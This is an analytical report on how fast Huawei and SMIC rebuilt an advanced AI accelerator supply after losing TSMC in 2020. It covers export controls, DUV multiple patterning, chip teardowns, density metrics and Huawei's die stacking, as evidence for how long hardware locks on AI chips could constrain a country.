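# Huawei Ascend and SMIC output as evidence of how fast China can rebuild an AI chip supply

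## What would count as rebuilding an AI chip supply?

Huawei is a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company that designs the Ascend line of accelerators, specialised chips for training and running AI models. Its most advanced chips were made by TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), until US export rules ended that trade in September 2020. Huawei has since rebuilt part of its supply with Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. Their progress is evidence of how fast a large industrial country can replace advanced chips that it can no longer buy.

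That record matters in practice to people who work on AI governance, because some of their proposals would build locks into AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or runs slowly until its operator gets another key. This leaves open who would issue the keys. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield describes an arrangement in which the chips for a frontier training run would start working only after every party had cryptographically approved the workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) attributes a looser variant to Petrie and colleagues, which would require the consent of all or a majority of a defined set of governments. Governed compute means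 AI chips whose large-scale use depends on approval that no single government controls.

Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control and rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Its proponents have not settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if a signatory stops responding.

Even if AI chips had hardware locks, a government that disliked the terms could make its own chips without them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues for such locks but acknowledges that no mechanism would stop "a country capable of independent chip production" from doing so. If a country starts without that capability, the locks would limit it for roughly as long as it takes to rebuild a chip supply.

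Huawei's experience is only a rough guide to how fast a country could rebuild its chip supply after leaving an agreement, because the country could start before it leaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) highlights the case of a country that joins, builds up a chip supply chain while a member, and then withdraws. A reluctant government could also prepare before on-chip controls take effect. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. The government would therefore have five and a half to eight years of warning. By comparison, as of December 2026, Huawei has gone a little over six years without TSMC as an open supplier.

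### Inside an accelerator

People use the word "chip" for both a die and a package. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished unit, which joins one or more dies to their memory, and the "units" in shipment figures are packages. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a package as a logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sitting side by side on an interposer. The logic die does the arithmetic. HBM, a stack of memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die, which would otherwise sit idle. The interposer is usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, and its thousands of short connections carry far more data than an ordinary circuit board could.

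A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, also has two logic dies, each about 665 square millimetres. If an estimate puts Huawei's output at a million of these dies, that is enough for at most half a million accelerators, and fewer after packaging failures.

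Engineers first design the chip in specialised software. A foundry then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern. Machines test the wafer and cut it into dies, and the share of dies that work well enough to sell is the yield. Meanwhile, a memory maker stacks and bonds memory dies to make HBM. A packaging plant mounts the logic and memory on an interposer and tests the result, which then goes into a server. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished accelerators, even if the other plants have spare capacity.

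HiSilicon, Huawei's in-house chip arm, designs its AI chips as well as the Kirin processors in its phones. SMIC now makes logic dies for Huawei, as TSMC once did. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for which South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are established suppliers. Nvidia, the American company usually compared with Huawei, designs its accelerators and has TSMC manufacture them.

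Further upstream, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print chip patterns, including the only ones that use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres). China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines (DUV, 193 nanometres) and patterns each of its finest layers in several passes.

### What "7 nanometre" means

The names of chip manufacturing processes, such as "7nm", once roughly matched physical measurements but are now labels for generations. SMIC calls its successive advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and all three belong to the 7nm class. Working for the research firm SemiAnalysis, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart and measured a Huawei phone processor built on N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* reports that the chip's transistor gates repeat every 57 nanometres and its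 finest wires every 32.5, both far more than 7 nanometres.

A single measured length can mislead as badly as a process name. Those wires sit about 10% closer together than the ones in Intel's latest laptop processors, which use 18A, a process several generations newer by name, but SMIC has not overtaken Intel. According to the same teardown, N+3 packs logic about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process, and is behind N6 in maturity and cost. Transistor density is a more useful comparison. Epoch AI puts N+3 at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin generation. The boundaries between process classes are still imprecise. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7nm process in one place and a 5–7nm equivalent in another, so a headline about a Chinese "5nm chip" may reflect a real advance or a generous choice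 of label.

### How Huawei lost its supplier

The cut-off came in stages over sixteen months, and the first stage did not stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List. Nobody may supply US-controlled items to a listed organisation without a licence. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment accusing Huawei of, among other things, illegal exports to Iran, and set a presumption that officials would deny licence applications.

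But the listing covered only items subject to US export regulations. A chip made in Taiwan was subject to them if it contained enough controlled American content, or if it met a fairly narrow test based on the American technology used to make it. Huawei's chips could fall outside both conditions, and TSMC kept taking Huawei's orders for another year.

The rule that ended this took effect on 15 May 2020. A chip designed by Huawei or a listed affiliate now needed a licence before anyone could ship it to Huawei, if the plant that made it relied on essential equipment derived from specified US technology (Federal Register, 2020). Test equipment counted as essential. Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship without a licence until 14 September.

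TSMC complied with the U.S. sanctions. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that the company had accepted no new orders or production starts from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers after 14 September. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

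On the same call, an analyst asked whether anyone could build an advanced factory without American content within five or ten years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, answered that it would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not trying. His answer is representative of what experts expected in 2020, but TSMC could buy the best tools in the world and had no reason to look for others.

Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until 17 August 2020, when the Commerce Department (2020) extended the licence requirement to foreign-made chips produced with US technology whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The department also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said Huawei had been working through third parties.

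The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020 over alleged ties to the Chinese military. The terms were milder than Huawei's. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, including EUV equipment. Officials would judge everything else case by case. A DUV machine that prints 28nm chips can also help print 7nm chips with enough extra steps, so it is not uniquely required for either. Huawei lost its foundry in 2020, but SMIC, which would replace it, still had a way to get much of its foreign equipment, at least until later controls narrowed its access. A country that faced a complete embargo on tools from the first day would start in a worse position.

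### Four milestones

Measuring the rebuild time requires a start date and an end date. The start is easy to set at 14 September 2020, the last day TSMC could ship to Huawei under the May rule. The end date depends on what one thinks Huawei lost, and there are at least four reasonable answers.

1. A first working advanced chip. Somebody can buy a product whose 7nm-class logic die came from a Chinese foundry. Cost and yield do not matter.
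2. Volume production. Huawei ships hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, with parts from anywhere.
3. Production without foreign dies or memory. The logic dies and the memory both come from Chinese plants, though those plants may use foreign machines and materials.
4. Frontier scale. Output is large enough to matter at the leading edge of AI, either because it would fill one leading training cluster or because it bears comparison with a year's output from Nvidia.

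The date of the first working chip depends on whose chip one counts. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7nm-class chips, which would put the milestone about two years after the cut-off. Huawei returned in late 2023, about three years after the cut-off, with a phone processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. A phone processor is also easier to make than an accelerator, because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. The recent Kirin that the STEEL Team measured covers about 140 square millimetres, roughly a fifth of the area of one Ascend 910C die.

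Huawei was producing AI chips in volume before it could do so without foreign components. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, which meets any sensible threshold for volume. But a teardown of the 910C, that year's leading model, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. The unit count alone therefore overstates how much of the supply China had rebuilt. The start date for the rebuilding is also unclear, because Huawei was not completely cut off while it was still smuggling in TSMC dies.

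Some cases of home production are also hard to classify. One version of Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, probably avoids HBM and uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. If so, Huawei has given up bandwidth but needs no foreign memory for this chip. A much stricter test would require the factories to run without foreign supplies too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography needs, and that Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of blank wafers. The third milestone does not apply this stricter test, because a stock of machines can keep producing after imports stop, whereas a stock of dies only runs down. The dependence would still matter to a state under embargo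 as machines wore out and materials ran short.

Frontier scale needs a common unit, because a count of packages treats a weak chip and a strong one alike. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's method is to divide each model's peak processing power by that of an H100, multiply by the number of units, and add up the results:

H100-equivalents = sum over models of (units × peak processing power of the model ÷ peak processing power of an H100)

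Ascend supply looks much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in H100-equivalents instead of units. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend units and 5.9 million Nvidia units, so Huawei has about a quarter as many. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, which puts Huawei at under 4% of Nvidia's total. The percentage falls because the average Ascend is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100, while the average Nvidia unit is equivalent to nearly four.

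These are theoretical figures that don't account for memory, networking or software. Epoch AI expects real Ascend performance to fall further short because Huawei's software is less mature. Differences in memory can also be large. For example, the two versions of the Ascend 950 share a compute die, so they score about the same in H100-equivalents, but one has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the other has 4.

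The two measures of frontier scale also differ greatly in size. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. Nvidia sells millions a year, so a country could supply one training cluster long before it could match Nvidia's annual sales.

Experts who seem to disagree about China's progress are often talking about different milestones. Ansari's survey quotes Belfield, who reports that most assessments put a home-grown Chinese supply "years if not decades away". It also cites Cheung, who says Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and Shrivastava, who says China is generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography. All three can be right, because designing a competitive chip, building the machines to make it, and producing it by the million without imports are separate achievements.

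Under an agreement that limits compute, which milestone matters depends on the limit's purpose. A limit meant to prevent a single unapproved training run fails once a state can gather a large enough cluster of unlocked chips, whether their dies are made at home or come from a foreign stockpile. A state that wanted to keep pace with the countries in the agreement year after year would need to make its own dies and memory in quantities close to Nvidia's, which would take far longer.

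## How does SMIC make 7nm-class chips without EUV?

The light in SMIC's DUV machines has too long a wavelength to print the finest layers of a 7nm-class chip in one exposure. SMIC prints a coarser pattern, then uses coating and etching to turn each line into two or more finer ones. Intel and TSMC did the same before they had EUV, so engineers understand the method well, but it takes many extra steps and leaves little room for error.

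### How fine a line DUV can print

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and projects a shrunken image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. If the lines and the gaps are equally wide, each is half a pitch across. ASML gives the smallest feature a machine can print by a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which for parallel lines reads:

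half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the coating and the corrections that engineers draw into the mask, and physics does not let it fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines keep water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, which is close to the limit but workable in a factory, the result is:

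0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

That is a pitch of about 80 nm. Even at k1's physical limit of 0.25, the pitch would only fall to about 71 nm. EUV machines have a much smaller numerical aperture, usually 0.33, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter, so the k1 that gives the 80 nm pitch would give about 23 nm with EUV. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) puts the limit for straight EUV lines at 26 nm.

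Only the transistors and the lowest few metal layers of a chip need a pitch below 80 nm. The transistors sit at the bottom, and the dozen or so layers of metal wiring above them, numbered upwards from M0, get coarser with height.

### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines out of every printed one. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes the steps:

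1. Print temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch the machine can manage, such as 80 nm.
2. Coat the wafer with a thin film of even thickness, which covers the tops of the mandrels, their sides and the gaps between them.
3. Etch straight down. This strips the film from the tops and the gaps but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. Dissolve the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain for every mandrel, so the pitch is now 40 nm.

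The spacers then act as a stencil for etching the layer below. The film's thickness sets the spacers' width, so the lithography machine never has to print anything that narrow.

Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set, so an 80 nm pitch becomes 20 nm. The 2019 experiment started with lines printed at a 128 nm pitch and ended with a grating at 32 nm.

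This technique works very well for straight, evenly spaced lines. *Circuit-Guided Exploration* lists 20 nm as the limit for DUV with quadruple patterning, which is finer than the limit it lists for a single EUV exposure, and rates the relative cost as medium, compared with high for EUV. The difficulties come from turning those lines into a circuit.

The film wraps around the end of each mandrel, so the spacers form closed loops that the factory must cut into separate wires. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, describes a scheme that needs at least three masks for one layer, one for the lines and two for the cuts. Double and quadruple patterning have the same minimum, because the second set of spacers needs another round of coating and etching but no new line mask. Cuts that sit close together may themselves need double patterning. EUV can often print the lines with the breaks already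 in them.

Multiple patterning also makes alignment harder. The spacers line themselves up with the mandrels, but the cuts and the vias (the vertical connections between layers) come from separate masks. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) notes that features from different masks get harder to align as the number of patterning steps grows. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, a DUV machine that ASML may still sell to China positions each layer to within 1.6 nm, while ASML's latest DUV model, which China cannot buy, is accurate to within less than 1 nm. The gaps between SMIC's finest wires are about 10 nm wide, so a 1.6 nm error takes up about a sixth of the gap.

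Small errors in the mandrels also carry through to the final lines. If the mandrels are slightly too wide, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between wide and narrow. Engineers call this pitch walking, and Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* warns that it can degrade a chip's speed, power efficiency or signal quality. Such errors can arise in both of quadruple patterning's two rounds.

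A modern chip already goes through about fifty rounds of lithography, according to *DSA-aware multiple patterning*, and its masks can cost millions of dollars. Each extra mask adds time and cost because it means another pass through the lithography machine, followed by more etching and inspection. A layer with three masks occupies the machine three times, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. Each pass can also create defects, which lower the yield. heise online reports that N+3 is considered expensive and probably depends on subsidies.

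### The layers of the Kirin 9030

The Kirin 9030, the phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025, shows how far SMIC has taken these techniques. STEEL Team and colleagues measured its pitches layer by layer. By the Rayleigh formula, DUV can print a pitch above about 71 nm directly, needs double patterning down to about 36 nm, and needs quadruple patterning below that. The measured pitches fit those bands well:

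| Layer of N+3 | Measured pitch | Patterning it implies | Pitch the machine prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadruple | 128 nm |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | quadruple | 130 nm |
| M1 | 38 nm | double | 76 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | double | 80 nm |
| M3 | 44 nm | double | 88 nm |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | single | 80–82 nm |

SMIC has pushed double patterning close to its limit. M1 needs a printed pitch of 76 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. The M0 wires are spaced slightly too closely for double patterning, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6, the closest comparison, has an M0 pitch of about 40 nm, which doesn't require quadruple patterning.

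To get these figures, the team photographed the bare die, cut very thin slices through its logic and memory, and examined them under an electron microscope from two perpendicular directions. The images show the spacing of the features but not which machine made them, so the team had to infer the patterning method. The M0 wires provide extra evidence because their widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, as expected from repeated spacers. The fins were harder to interpret. Their spacing in the processor cores fitted two explanations, but a memory block, which the team had first mistaken for an unusual kind of logic, pointed to a single grid printed at 128 nm.

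STEEL Team and colleagues warn that their fin measurements come from "a handful of cuts" and that the absolute numbers are approximate. They are more confident that N+3's fins are taller and narrower than N6's. They also say that more sampling might reveal finer divisions among the upper metal layers. A teardown of chips on sale cannot show how many others SMIC discarded.

### Where the density comes from

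The team calculates that N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6, which uses EUV for some layers. Both figures use the Bohr metric, a weighted average of the transistor densities of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%).

SMIC's 5% density lead over TSMC comes entirely from shorter standard cells, the small blocks of equal height that designers lay out in rows to build logic. SMIC's cells are 228 nm high and TSMC's are 240 nm, while the transistor gates are 57 nm apart in both processes.

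SMIC used several design tricks to make its cells this small. The current in each transistor flows through thin upright fins of silicon, and N+3 uses only two fins per transistor, where early fin-based processes used three or four. SMIC also places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which saves height, while N6 puts it to one side. N+3 separates neighbouring cells with one narrow isolating break instead of two. It also fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, which gives designers more ways to route signals.

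These techniques have drawbacks. Transistors with fewer fins carry less current, narrow single breaks make a transistor's behaviour depend more on its neighbours, and the three-to-two wiring complicates both layout and patterning. TSMC also used two-fin cells and single breaks in N6, but it offers faster three-fin cells for the parts of a chip that limit its speed. STEEL Team and colleagues found only two-fin cells in the logic they examined on the Kirin, even in its fastest core. They suggest that SMIC has a narrower choice of cells because it serves fewer customers and because China's chip-design software is more limited.

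The Kirin 9030 Pro is well behind its competitors. It performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, which makes Apple's core more than five times as efficient. The main core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip built on TSMC's 5nm process, is 57% faster than the Kirin's fastest core at about the same power.

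These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, because Huawei's core designs are also a few generations old. A fair test would compare the same design made on both N+3 and N6, and nobody outside China can do that. The N6 chip in the teardown was a MediaTek processor for budget phones, about a fifth of the Kirin's size. It is useful for comparing dimensions but not speed.

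### Is N+3 a 5nm process?

SMIC's N+3 process does not match commercial 5nm processes, at least by density. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a separate teardown, classes N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7nm process and finds it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5nm processes. SemiAnalysis's figures also show a gap. N+3 has about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the roughly 138 million that the STEEL team estimates would match TSMC's N5.

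Some of the confusion probably comes from looser wording in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), which TechInsights published a week after its first report. There, TechInsights described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology", which is compatible with the density finding but easy to shorten to "5nm".

SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense than the most compact cells on Intel's 18A, although its M0 pitch is 10% tighter. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* contains a similar error, using the tighter pitch to claim that the Kirin has 10% higher transistor density than Panther Lake, Intel's laptop processor on 18A.

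M0 wires are short links inside a single cell, so their pitch is a poor measure of how tightly a whole chip can be packed. Intel's 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake uses 36 nm because Intel built it largely from high-performance cells with looser wiring. Intel also has less need for tight wires because 18A runs its power lines along the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. SMIC has to fit both on the front, and in the Kirin each power line is more than twice as wide as a signal wire. As Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out, Intel also has a newer type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel.

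A fine M0 pitch doesn't require advanced equipment either. Quadruple patterning can in principle reach a 20 nm pitch, so SMIC could place the wires even closer together. But it is unclear whether it could then cut them accurately, connect them to the layers above and keep their electrical resistance low. The Kirin's M0 trenches already narrow more towards the bottom than the trenches above them, which the STEEL team attributes to the M0 trenches' tight pitch and depth.

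### What could follow N+3

The Kirin 9030 on N+3 came about two years after the Kirin 9000S, Huawei's first phone chip on N+2. STEEL Team and colleagues have sketched two further steps, N+4 and N+5. Both are theoretical, and SMIC has not announced either.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 252 nm | about 63 nm | about 93 | scaled from N+3 by cell area |
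| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 | teardown |
| N+4 | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| N+5 | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 | SemiAnalysis estimate |

The two projected densities come from scaling N+3's density to the assumed smaller cell size. They are therefore only as reliable as the assumed dimensions, and they don't predict cost, yield or dates.

For N+4, SMIC would shorten each cell by cutting the M0 wires that run through it from five to four. The M2 pitch would then have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, just past the limit of double patterning, so M2 would also need quadruple patterning. M1 probably would too, unless SMIC gave up its three-to-two wiring. The team considers each change plausible but expects the combination to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

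If N+4 succeeds, it would match TSMC's N5 in density. Huawei was among N5's first customers in 2020, so N+4 would only restore the density Huawei had when it lost access to TSMC. In autumn 2026, Huawei's newest phone processor still appeared to use N+3.

N+5 would need a larger change, because SMIC would have to move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done with its power lines. That would reduce crowding on the front, so some of the finest wires could be spaced further apart. SMIC would also have to thin the wafer and align the new structures on the back with the transistors on the front. The estimated density would match that of the high-performance cells in Intel's 18A, at a much higher cost.

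### Stacking dies with LogicFolding

Huawei can also fit more transistors into a chip by stacking them. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, calls this method LogicFolding and defines it as splitting a chip's circuits across two or more layers of silicon.

The main benefit is shorter wires. Signals in a modern chip spend much of their time and energy travelling between transistors, and the connection between two parts of a circuit can be far shorter if they are stacked than if they sit side by side. Hybrid bonding joins the two layers by fusing copper pads on one die to copper pads on the other, without solder. In Huawei's first version, the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart. He reports that folding one representative core shortened its wiring by about 30%, and that the chip's top clock speed rose by nearly 13%, to 3.1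 GHz.

A pad every 1.5 micrometres is dense for packaging but sparse compared with the transistors. At N+3's density, there is one connection for every few hundred transistors, so designers have to choose which signals cross between the layers. He calls the first version "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected paths.

The first LogicFolding chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the video channel Geekerwan identified an upper die made on N+3, which does most of the computing, and a lower die made on N+2, which holds cache memory and input/output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Each processor core spans both dies, with its caches directly below the units that use them. The American chip designer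 AMD already bonds extra cache to its processors in a similar way, although Huawei's connections are much denser. Huawei's design is less ambitious than spreading the logic evenly over both layers, which He expects to come later.

Huawei says the new chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Neither number is comparable with the 113.4 million from the teardown.

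One is his formula, which calculates density as two transistors divided by the area of one gate pitch times one cell height. For N+3, that is 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million per square millimetre, almost exactly Huawei's starting figure. The formula assumes two transistors at every gate position and no space lost to the breaks between cells. The Bohr metric uses whole cells and gives a result about a quarter lower for the same silicon.

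The other reason is that Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by only the area that the stack covers. If the 238 million transistors are spread over two layers, each square millimetre of silicon holds about 119 million on average, fewer than the 155 million of the older flat chip. The transistors have not become smaller, and on the lower die they are probably larger.

The same caution applies to Huawei's long-term target. Huawei (2026) announced that its chips will reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. He's paper puts that year's density at more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 295 million on the Bohr scale, the figure SemiAnalysis uses for the same roadmap. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI accelerator from 2026, and got 460 million. If every company counted layers this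 way, Huawei's 2031 target would be below what AMD could claim in 2026.

Stacking also doesn't help a company that is short of advanced wafers make more chips, because each chip needs two dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro's dies, gives each die an area of about 121 square millimetres. One phone chip therefore takes about 241 square millimetres of silicon, compared with roughly 140 for the Kirin 9030, although some of the extra silicon can come from the older and simpler N+2 process.

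Opinions of the idea differ. Hutcheson (2026), writing for TechInsights in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, sees "little new here". Bernstein analysts quoted by IT之家 call the idea an underrated breakthrough and estimate that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, but they regard yield and heat as unsolved problems for mass production. Heat is a concern because one working die sits on top of another. Huawei responds that shorter wires waste less energy, and it reports that the new chip's AI unit uses 66% less power than its predecessor's at the same performance. Huawei took that measurement itself, on a phone chip that runs on a few watts, whereas an AI accelerator uses hundreds.

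TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an accelerator with the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then, Huawei intends to improve its Ascend chips by joining several dies in one package and using less dense forms of stacking, so the number of transistors on each logic die will depend on how densely SMIC can pack them using DUV.

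## What did the Huawei Mate 60 reveal in 2023?

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. The phone had 5G, although her department's export controls had kept Huawei almost entirely out of the 5G phone market for nearly three years. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no details of its processor, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

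### What the teardown found

TechInsights found that SMIC had used its N+2 process to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor, a new HiSilicon design called the Kirin 9000S. Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back* recounts that the phone reached the firm's Ottawa offices less than a week after it went on sale. Analysts removed the processor's epoxy and recognised SMIC's work from features on the die. They then measured the spacing of its fins, gates and lowest wires, which was smaller than in SMIC's 14nm process and larger than in the 5nm chips the firm had examined.

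With the Mate 60, Huawei had a working flagship chip again. The die covers 107 square millimetres, almost the same as the 105 of the 2020 Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei on a 5nm process. Based on density estimates by STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC's N+2 process fits about a third fewer transistors into that area.

The most important finding was probably that the chip contained SRAM cells, the fast memory built into the logic die. A phone processor needs large blocks of SRAM, which are among the densest structures on a chip and the hardest to make without defects. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process without EUV lithography that the firm had found in a commercial product with such cells.

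The phone still relied on foreign technology. Its memory chips came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 report from a Washington think tank, says HiSilicon probably designed the processor with pirated American software. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm plant needs. The Mate 60 therefore meets the first milestone, a working 7nm-class die from a Chinese foundry, but none of the stricter ones.

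### What the industry already knew

A year before the Mate 60, TechInsights had found a 7nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin miner. A mining chip is easier to make than a phone processor because it doesn't need dense SRAM. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* suggested that the chip might lead to "a true 7nm process" with memory cells, which is a fair description of SMIC's later N+2 process.

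Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, questioned whether the miner's process should be called 7nm, because its fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10nm process and two other key pitches were the same. TechInsights kept the label after a closer comparison found many similarities to TSMC's 7nm process.

SMIC's ability to make the chip without EUV was not surprising either, since TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips by 2018 with only DUV machines. Abt made the same point about the miner in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* for TechInsights, but expected SMIC's capacity to be "very limited". Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected even the miner.

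Seven weeks before the Mate 60 launched, *China's Huawei poised to overcome US ban with return of 5G phones* (Kirton, 2023) reported that three research firms expected Huawei to return to 5G by the end of the year with chips from SMIC. The firms guessed that SMIC would use its older N+1 process, and they forecast small volumes. One forecast shipments of 2 to 4 million phones because it expected fewer than half the chips to work, and another thought 10 million possible.

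So the technique should not have surprised anyone who followed the industry. The timing was new, and so was Huawei's willingness to rely on SMIC for its flagship phone, which made little sense unless SMIC could supply millions of chips. CSIS was more surprised that so many American leaders seemed not to have expected it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, declined to comment until he knew more about the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) released a letter in which ten senior Republicans called themselves "extremely troubled and perplexed" and demanded full blocking sanctions on both companies, the end of all their export licences and criminal charges against their executives.

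In October 2022, the Commerce Department barred American equipment, parts and expert help for Chinese plants making logic chips at 16nm or below. According to CSIS, the aim was to push China's best chip manufacturing back to a level less advanced than 14nm. Ten months later, SMIC's manufacturing had advanced instead.

CSIS attributes much of this to export controls that came late. SMIC had been developing its N+2 process since at least early 2020. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Washington approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Japan's equipment controls began only in July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in September, after the phone had gone on sale. The Mate 60 therefore shows what SMIC could do with machines it had largely been free to buy.

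### Had the controls failed?

Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were plainly failing. They judged the Kirin 9000S to be on a par with Qualcomm phone chips one to two years old and thought SMIC's yield was good. Their sources in China put the defect rate at about 0.14 per square centimetre, which would leave roughly 86% of dies this size free of fatal defects, although some of those would still fail speed or power tests. They also noted that the structures in TechInsights' images looked clean and uniform, and that users' tests showed little variation between phones, whereas a foundry with poor yields often has to accept more uneven chips. They conceded that none of this was "bullet proof".

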